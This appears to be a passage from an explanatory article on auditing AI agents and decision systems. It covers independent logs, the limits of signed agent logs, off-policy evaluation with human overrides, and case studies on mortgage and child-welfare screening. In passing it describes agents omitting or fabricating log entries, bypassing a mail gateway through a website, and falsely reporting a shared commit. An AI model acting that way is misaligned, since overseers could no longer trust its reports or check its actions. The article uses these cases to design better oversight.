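| B | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded its approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email to a press address. The gateway delivered it, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violated the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
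| D | The agent's log names no grant and lacks a correlation identifier. The server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails. The gateway's log shows four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state D, the missing server log might have contained a grant, so failing to find one doesn't prove that nobody approved the email. The auditor should report the lost log as a fault, but should not report the missing grant as a violation.

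State C is more debatable. A person using the account apparently clicked to confirm the email, so the firm could argue that its original claim was true. Zhao replies that the record shows only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under that account. Zhao also cites a draft internet standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations are insufficient unless they are tied to a grant. The evidence therefore contradicts the revised claim, which requires a grant, but neither proves nor disproves the original one. A firm that wants clicks in a chat window to count as confirmation would have to say so in its policy, and readers could then judge how much that promise is worth.

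Contradicting the claim is also much easier than supporting it. If the agent sent 400 such emails in March, one without a grant would contradict the claim. To support it, the firm would need a matching grant for all 400 and evidence that the agent sent no others.

### Why an intact log may still be incomplete

Zhao derives three conditions that the evidence has to meet before it can support such a claim:

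- **Coverage:** the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. One way is to have a system outside the agent's control record every relevant action.
- **Authorisation:** where the policy requires approval of particular arguments, an independent record must show that a person approved them. A record that someone approved "send email" does not show that she approved this recipient and this attachment.
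- **Completeness:** the firm must show that no entries are missing, as well as that nobody has altered the existing ones.

To prove this, suppose the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs both, so the claim is true. If it also sends a third email without a grant and does not log it, the claim is false, but the log is identical. A test that uses only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable", even if the log is signed or hash-chained.

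An experiment cited by Zhao reached a similar result. In *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint, Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's host software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the host software flagged all 28. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the experiment measures how well each method detects them, not how often they occur in real logs.

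The proof also assumes that the agent's log never contains an invented action and that the independent systems record accurately. A real gateway can have bugs, and a real agent might avoid it by uploading the document to a website. Zhao accepts that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and has not tested the method on real records. Researchers could do so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some entries and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict.

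By these standards, Claude Code's events are useful but cannot support a claim on their own. Claude Code writes both the permission event and the result event, so they count as one source. A `user_temporary` entry resembles the confirmation in state C. It shows that the software logged a choice, but not which command the user approved, unless the customer has turned on the extra details.

Zhao says these conditions don't require a person to approve every action separately, because one grant can cover a batch, such as five named documents for one recipient. The person then makes one decision that she has time to consider, and software can check each email against it. This addresses the concern that separate approvals would soon lead to careless clicking, which makes approvals worthless.

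### Choosing a second record

An organisation need not build an independent log for everything an agent does. A misread file is easy to correct, but a sent email is not. For consequential actions, another system often keeps a suitable record already:

| Action | Possible second record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Mail gateway | A message sent through a website |
| Changing shared code | Log of the server that stores the code | Changes still on the developer's computer |
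| Deleting files in online storage | The storage provider's access log | Deletions, if the customer has not turned on logging for them |
| Running a command on a laptop | Security software on the laptop | Commands that it does not monitor |
| Paying an invoice | Bank statement | Who approved the payment |

The agent's log needs an identifier that leads to the second record. When the extra details are turned on, Claude Code's result event for a successful commit (a saved set of changes to the code) includes the commit's identifier. An auditor can look for that identifier on the server. If it isn't there, the agent has saved the change on the developer's computer but has not shared it, even if the agent's final message reported that it had.

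Scripts need more care because one approved command can start a script that changes a hundred records, while Claude Code would log only one decision and one result. Its tracing feature, which is still in a test phase, can pass an identifier to the script so that the script's own log entries join the same trace. This works only if the script is written to use that identifier. Otherwise, the hundred changes will appear only in the database's log.

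The second record should also distinguish the agent from its user. When a developer starts a session, Claude Code has no account of its own and its events carry her identity. If it also uses her login for the code server, the server will record its changes as hers. When a team shares Claude Code through a chat channel, the record may not show who gave the instruction. The agent works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify that person. Giving each agent a separate login, and recording the name of the person who gave the task in another field, solves both problems. It would also have helped in state E, where the auditor could not tell whether the agent or a colleague had sent the fourth email.

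## Evaluating the model and the process from the records

An organisation can use its records of many cases to find out whether its model makes good recommendations, and whether staff and software improve on them or make them worse. The records must include both the recommendation and the executed action. Suppose a model recommends telephoning a claimant, staff send a letter instead, and the claimant never replies. An analyst who saw only the recommendation would wrongly count this as a failed call. With only the executed action, the analyst would correctly count a failed letter but would not know that the model had recommended a call.

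### Editors' locks on a news site

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attempt to deal with this problem at Microsoft, using software called the Decision Service. It learned which option to choose by trying several and observing the results. On the MSN homepage, it chose which of a few dozen editor-selected articles to display most prominently and counted a click as a success. To keep learning, it picked an article at random 33% of the time and otherwise used the one it currently rated best. It logged the article, the probability with which it had chosen that article, the information it had about the visitor, and whether the visitor clicked within ten minutes.

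Editors sometimes locked an article in place, for example when news broke, which overrode the software's choice. Agarwal and colleagues report that systems typically record only the editors' replacement in such cases. But the stored probability is for the article the software had picked.

Suppose the software picks at random from 20 articles 33% of the time, and it randomly picks a sports story that is not its top-ranked article. The probability of that pick was 33% divided by 20, or 1.65%. But the editors have locked in an election story, so every visitor sees it instead. If the log records the election story with a probability of 1.65%, an analyst will treat it as a rare random pick and count a single click on it about 61 times. The click should count once, because the visitor was certain to see the story.

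To measure the damage, Agarwal and colleagues took a day of MSN data and replaced 10% of the logged actions in the training data, leaving the probabilities unchanged. The performance they then estimated from the training data differed by a factor of three from the performance on correct test data. Without the fault, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other. Replacing visitors' browsing history with default values in 20% of the training data made the estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2.

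The Decision Service avoided the mismatch by logging each choice when the software made it, before anyone could override it. The logged probability is then the probability of the logged action, but the log omits any override. In the example, the log would record that the software chose the sports story and that nobody clicked on it, but not that nobody saw it.

Microsoft's *Defer event activation* describes a setting in Personalizer, a later Microsoft service, that let a website ask for a choice in advance and confirm it only once the visitor had seen the result. Personalizer did not learn from unconfirmed choices. Microsoft scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026.

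### Inverse propensity scoring

The stored probability matters because of a method called inverse propensity scoring. It estimates how well a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each case) would have done, using data that a different policy produced. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls the policy that produced the data the logging policy, and the one under evaluation the target policy. Agarwal and colleagues give this formula:

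value(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × rₜ / pₜ

- π is the target policy, such as "always call".
- N is the number of logged cases, t numbers them from 1 to N, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- xₜ is what the system knew about case t.
- aₜ is the logged action.
- 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} equals 1 if the target policy would have chosen the logged action, and 0 if not.
- rₜ is the reward, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
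- pₜ is the probability with which the logging policy chose aₜ in that case.

Dividing by pₜ corrects for how often each action occurred. If the logging policy calls one claimant in four, each claimant who gets a call represents four people, so her result counts four times. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of choosing every action the target policy would choose. It is less precise when the probabilities are small, because a few cases then count heavily.

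The method's main attraction is that one log can be used to evaluate many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the data was collected. An A/B test, which runs two policies side by side on randomly chosen users, needs new data for each comparison. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies from one log takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

In a pipeline with overrides, the probability that the model recommends an action is different from the probability that the pipeline executes it. The second probability depends on the model and on everything that can change its recommendation. In the terms of *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, the logging policy for executed actions is the whole pipeline.

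### Calls and letters

An invented example shows how much the choice of probability matters. A benefits agency wants claimants to send in missing documents, and a model recommends reminding each of them by telephone or by letter. For a trial of 1,000 cases, it recommends each with probability 0.5. Staff send all the recommended letters but replace half of the 500 recommended calls with letters, because the telephone lines are busy. Calls succeed 60% of the time and letters 40%. If the numbers come out exactly as expected, the agency has these results:

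| Recommendation | Executed action | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Call | 250 | 150 |
| Call | Letter | 250 | 100 |
| Letter | Letter | 500 | 200 |

The agency now applies the formula to two target policies, "always call" and "always send a letter", in three ways:

| Logged action | Probability | Always call | Always letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | The model's: 0.50 for each | 150 / 0.50 / 1,000 = **0.30** | 300 / 0.50 / 1,000 = **0.60** |
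| Recommendation | The model's: 0.50 for each | 250 / 0.50 / 1,000 = **0.50** | 200 / 0.50 / 1,000 = **0.40** |
| Executed action | The pipeline's: 0.25 for a call, 0.75 for a letter | 150 / 0.25 / 1,000 = **0.60** | 300 / 0.75 / 1,000 = **0.40** |

The first row repeats the mistake from the news site. Its result for calls is half the true value, and its result for letters is too high, so letters seem twice as effective as calls. An agency that relied on it would stop telephoning people and have fewer successes.

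The other two rows are both correct, but they measure different things. The success rate is 0.50 if the model recommends a call every time and staff go on replacing half of the calls. A manager who can change the model but not the number of telephone lines needs this figure. The success rate rises to 0.60 if every claimant gets a call, which matters to a manager deciding whether to pay for more lines.

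The probability of 0.25 is the model's 0.5 multiplied by the 0.5 chance that staff let a recommended call go ahead. An analyst could also get 0.25 without a recommendation log, by counting 250 calls in 1,000 cases, but only because every claimant had the same chance of a call. If the model had recommended calls more often for some claimants than for others, the analyst would need the model's probability for each case.

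Leaving out the overridden cases can produce the same mistake. In the 750 cases that remain, the formula with the model's probabilities gives 0.40 for calls and 0.53 for letters. Staff overrode only calls, so the remaining cases are no longer evenly divided between calls and letters. The agency would have to use the new shares, one-third calls and two-thirds letters, to recover 0.60 and 0.40.

### When staff override the hard cases

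Staff usually override a recommendation for better reasons than a busy phone line. Suppose half of the claimants are easy to reach and half are hard to reach. Calls succeed with 80% of the easy-to-reach claimants and 40% of the hard-to-reach ones, while letters succeed with 60% and 20%. The averages are still 60% for calls and 40% for letters. This time, staff replace every recommended call to a hard-to-reach claimant with a letter.

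| Recommendation | Executed action | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Call | 250 easy | 200 |
| Call | Letter | 250 hard | 50 |
| Letter | Letter | 250 easy, 250 hard | 200 |

Weighting the executed actions by 0.25 and 0.75 now gives success rates of 0.80 for calls and 0.33 for letters. Calls appear to raise the success rate by 47 percentage points when the true figure is 20, because staff telephoned only people who were easy to reach. The 0.25 is an average of the 0.5 chance of a call for easy-to-reach claimants and the zero chance for hard-to-reach ones. No weighting can correct the estimate, because the records contain no calls to hard-to-reach claimants.

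The agency could correct the estimate if staff were less strict. Suppose they replaced 20% of recommended calls to easy claimants and 80% of those to hard ones. The probabilities of a call would then be 0.40 and 0.10. Staff would make 200 calls to easy claimants, with 160 successes, and 50 to hard claimants, with 20 successes. The formula gives (160 / 0.40 + 20 / 0.10) / 1,000, which is 0.60 again. To make this correction, the agency must have recorded how hard each claimant was to reach, including those whose recommendations staff followed, so reasons for overrides alone would not be enough.

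Often nobody has recorded what made a case hard, but the random recommendation can still be used to estimate the effect of a call. The 500 claimants with a recommended call and the 500 with a recommended letter are alike on average, since only chance separated them. The first group had a success rate of 0.50 and the second 0.40, whatever staff did afterwards, so recommending a call raised the success rate by 0.10. It also raised the share of claimants who were called from 0 to 0.50. If those calls produced the whole difference in success, the effect of a call is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, which is correct.

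Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate. The recommendation log supplies the two groups, and the log of executed actions supplies the 0.50 by which the agency divides. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided the recommendation, and the agency has the results for all 1,000 cases.
- The recommendation affected the result only through the executed action. This would fail if staff who saw "call" but sent a letter wrote a friendlier letter than usual.
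- No claimant would have received a call only because the model recommended a letter.
- One claimant's recommendation did not affect another's result, for instance by using up staff time.

The result applies only to claimants whose treatment depended on the recommendation, here the easy ones. If calls helped easy claimants by 10 points and hard ones by 30, the average effect would still be 20 points, but the calculation would give 10. The calculation also can't show how well calls would work for people staff never telephoned. The estimate is imprecise too, since with 1,000 cases a 95% confidence interval around 0.20 would run from roughly 0.08 to 0.32.

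### Where a gap in mortgage refusals comes from

An auditor who finds that one group fares worse than another needs to know whether the difference arises in the model or after it. US mortgage data allow auditors to check this on a large scale. Most lenders use automated underwriting systems, which assess an application's risk and recommend whether to accept it. A human underwriter at the lender then decides. Since 2018, lenders other than small ones have had to report both the system's result and the action taken, along with the applicant's credit score and debts.

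Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of these data to study nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Each application had gone through one of three government-related systems, which are not allowed to use race, ethnicity or a proxy such as neighbourhood. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding.

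If lenders had followed the automated recommendations exactly, the gap would also have been about 9 points. But when Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with the same recommendation, Black applicants were still 4.3 points more likely to be refused than White ones. Lenders must therefore have departed from the recommendations in ways that affected the two groups differently. An auditor who compared only the two totals might miss this and conclude that lenders had simply followed the recommendations.

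Some of these departures occur because a lender applies stricter rules to everyone, such as a higher minimum credit score. Bhutta and colleagues therefore compared applicants who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loan sizes, and who had applied to the same lender. The gap shrank to 2 points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and 1 for Hispanic applicants. Lenders were still more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the system had accepted and to approve White applicants whom it had not.

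The remaining gap could be due to discrimination or to something missing from the researchers' data, such as an applicant's savings. The automated recommendations provide a way to check, because the systems cannot consider race. Any racial gap in their recommendations among applicants who look identical in the researchers' data must therefore come from information that the systems have and the researchers lack. That gap was 1.5 points for Black applicants and close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

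Among the 100 largest lenders, Bhutta and colleagues found that those strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, while the least strict had almost none. Strict lenders would produce this pattern if they demanded more of all applicants on factors missing from the data. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that unequal treatment of similar applicants plays a smaller role than earlier research suggests. An influential 1996 study had put the unexplained gap at about 8 points.

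The conclusion has limits. A race-blind recommendation can still carry earlier discrimination into the result, for example if an applicant has a low credit score because employers treated her unfairly. The study also does not cover rules that disadvantage a group without a good business reason. For the unexplained refusals, lenders often cited an incomplete application or information they could not verify. Bhutta and colleagues found survey evidence that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, so some of these applicants may have failed because nobody helped them with the paperwork, but the mortgage data do not record how much help each applicant received.

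### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate, or "screen in". Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, using a model that predicts from county records, among other things, whether a child will be removed from home. The highest scores are labeled "mandatory", but a supervisor can override the label.

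For over a year, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have displayed. They could do this because the county had kept the displayed scores, which nobody could have reconstructed afterwards. Staff screened in 66% of the cases that had the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake.

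The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff also had the details of the telephone call and direct access to the county's records. The results are more encouraging than those of the experiments on automation bias among doctors, but the study was not an experiment and cannot establish which information caused the difference.

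*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would have happened without staff by comparing actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who used the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Staff overrode 21% of the mandatory labels. For the period of the fault, Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, which are suitable for testing a hypothetical rule but do not show how staff responded to the scores they saw at the time.

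The county then told the researchers that their data had problems. One identifier sometimes gave the same child several numbers, and a better variable was available for excluding families who already had an open case. The researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

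| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Entries after the tool's introduction | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Black–white gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black–white gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding about the gap held, but the accuracy result reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show whether the tool or the staff are more accurate. This reversal is a good reason to test identifiers before using records to compare people with software.

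The latest study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), estimates the tool's actual effect by comparing nearly 80,000 reports from before and after its introduction. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. These estimates assume that the gaps would have stayed the same without the tool. Two of the three researchers helped develop it.

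Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with a tool that decides alone "purely theoretical", since the county never intended to use it that way. The comparison is still useful to anyone considering full automation. The two results are also compatible, although one suggests that the staff reduced racial gaps and the other that the tool did. Staff may have produced smaller gaps with the tool than without it, and smaller gaps than the tool would have produced alone.

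The size of the improvement is less certain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap hardly changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 afterwards. They counted children from 2015 to 2018 and compared simple percentages, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports from 2010 to 2019.

### Outcomes that appear only after some actions

The accuracy figures from Allegheny have a more serious problem than duplicate identifiers, because the screening decision affects the outcome used to judge it. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months. But an investigation makes removal more likely, and the lack of one may make another report more likely. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which cleaning the data would not solve.

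In other cases the outcome is missing. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants and lends to 600, of whom 30 (5%) default. If it had lent to all 1,000, the default rate could have been anything from 3%, if none of the other 400 defaulted, to 43%, if all of them did.

Overrides give the bank a little more information, but it is easy to misread. Say an underwriter approves 50 applicants whom the model recommended declining, and only two default. If she chose these 50 because she had seen evidence of their savings, their results reveal little about the other applicants whom the model recommended declining, and are weak evidence that the model was too strict.

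A new system can also stop producing information that the old one provided. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before it acted on a computer that had stopped responding. Many computers recovered during that time, so engineers could calculate from old records what would have happened after a wait of two or five minutes. They estimated that a model could cut the wasted time by 19%. Once a deployed model acts after two minutes, nobody can observe whether the computer would have recovered in the third. Agarwal and colleagues note that engineers then need logged probabilities to estimate how well the alternatives would have worked.

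The best remedy is to use an outcome that is recorded regardless of the action taken. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records this way in a trial of a similar child welfare tool in another US county. The trial randomized whether staff could consult the score for each of 4,681 families. Children in families whose scores staff could consult had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although staff investigated about the same number of families overall. Hospitals admit injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the comparison does not depend on which families were screened in.

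The trial also illustrates why agreement with a model is a poor measure of its usefulness. An evaluation that only counted how often staff followed the score might have found no benefit, because staff did not investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff time on reading a family's history and left them more attention for the current report. The 21% is the effect of offering the tool, since staff did not have to consult it and did so in at least 73% of decisions. The trial could not include a group in which the tool decided alone, for legal and practical reasons.

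Where no outside record exists, an organisation can collect outcomes for a small random sample. The benefits agency could ask one claimant in 50, chosen at random, for a payslip whatever the model recommends, and keep paying in the meantime. It should not suspend payments at random. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below its threshold and accept some losses. The organisation should label these cases in the record so that analysts can separate them from ordinary ones and reviewers do not mistake them for errors.

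### Retraining on cases that the action changed

Developers often retrain a model on recent cases. If the organisation acted on the model's recommendations, those cases reflect the model's influence. A news site that never offers sports stories to older readers will have no clicks from them on sports, so the training data for its next model will contain no evidence that they would read any. More data of the same kind won't help, because it won't include those offers either.

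In health care, a model's success can make its predictions look wrong. In a hypothetical hospital, 40% of patients with a certain combination of symptoms would deteriorate without an antibiotic, and 10% would with one. The model issues an alert for 100 such patients, and nurses give the drug to 80 of them. If those 80 are no more or less ill than the rest, 8 of the treated patients and 8 of the 20 untreated ones deteriorate. A model retrained on symptoms and outcomes alone will estimate a 16% risk for these symptoms. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 30%, the alerts will stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients may deteriorate instead of 16.

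With a record of each dose, the developers can separate treated from untreated patients and see that the risk without treatment is 40%. A record of which alerts doctors accepted would be less reliable, since some patients never receive the drug their doctor ordered. In a real hospital, doctors would tend to treat the sickest patients first. The untreated patients would be healthier than average, so the estimated risk without treatment would be too low unless the record included the signs the doctors relied on. If every patient received the drug, there would be no untreated cases to learn from.

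Actions can also distort the labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict. If a benefits agency suspends a claim and ends it when the claimant does not reply, its records will show a closed case. A developer who treats every closed case as detected fraud will train the next model on cases wrongly labelled as fraud, including people who did not reply because they were in hospital or had moved house. The training data should distinguish claims that ended because of evidence from those that ended because a deadline passed.

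Corrections arrive late, so early data makes the original action look better than it was. An appeal may take six months to succeed, and a model retrained after one month would be trained on data that labels a wrongful suspension a success. The Decision Service had a similar problem with clicks that arrived at different speeds, and solved it by waiting the same fixed time after every choice before using the result. When Agarwal and colleagues let clicks on the two most popular articles count early, the estimated performance was 1.3 times the performance on the test data. An agency could likewise wait until the appeal period has passed, and correct the labels if a later appeal succeeds.

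Organisations cannot always avoid these problems by leaving a model unchanged, because its performance can decline. On MSN, a model trained on one day's data achieved 73% of a newly trained model's click rate on the second day and 46% on the third. Benefit claims change more slowly than news, but employers, rules and fraud change too.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a more careful approach in a system that decides whether to send a user a notification. Its developers trained the first version on the logs of the system it replaced. Such a model can assign unrealistic values to actions the old system never took, so they estimated its performance from the logged data before testing it on real users. After release, the new system kept trying some alternatives and retrained daily on the results. At first it did no better than the old system, but it improved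 as its own data replaced the old logs.

Even here, the final action depended on more than the model's first output. The model calculated a probability of sending each notification, and a separate controller adjusted the threshold to keep the total number of notifications close to the old system's. To apply inverse propensity scoring to these logs, an analyst needs the probability of sending after that adjustment.
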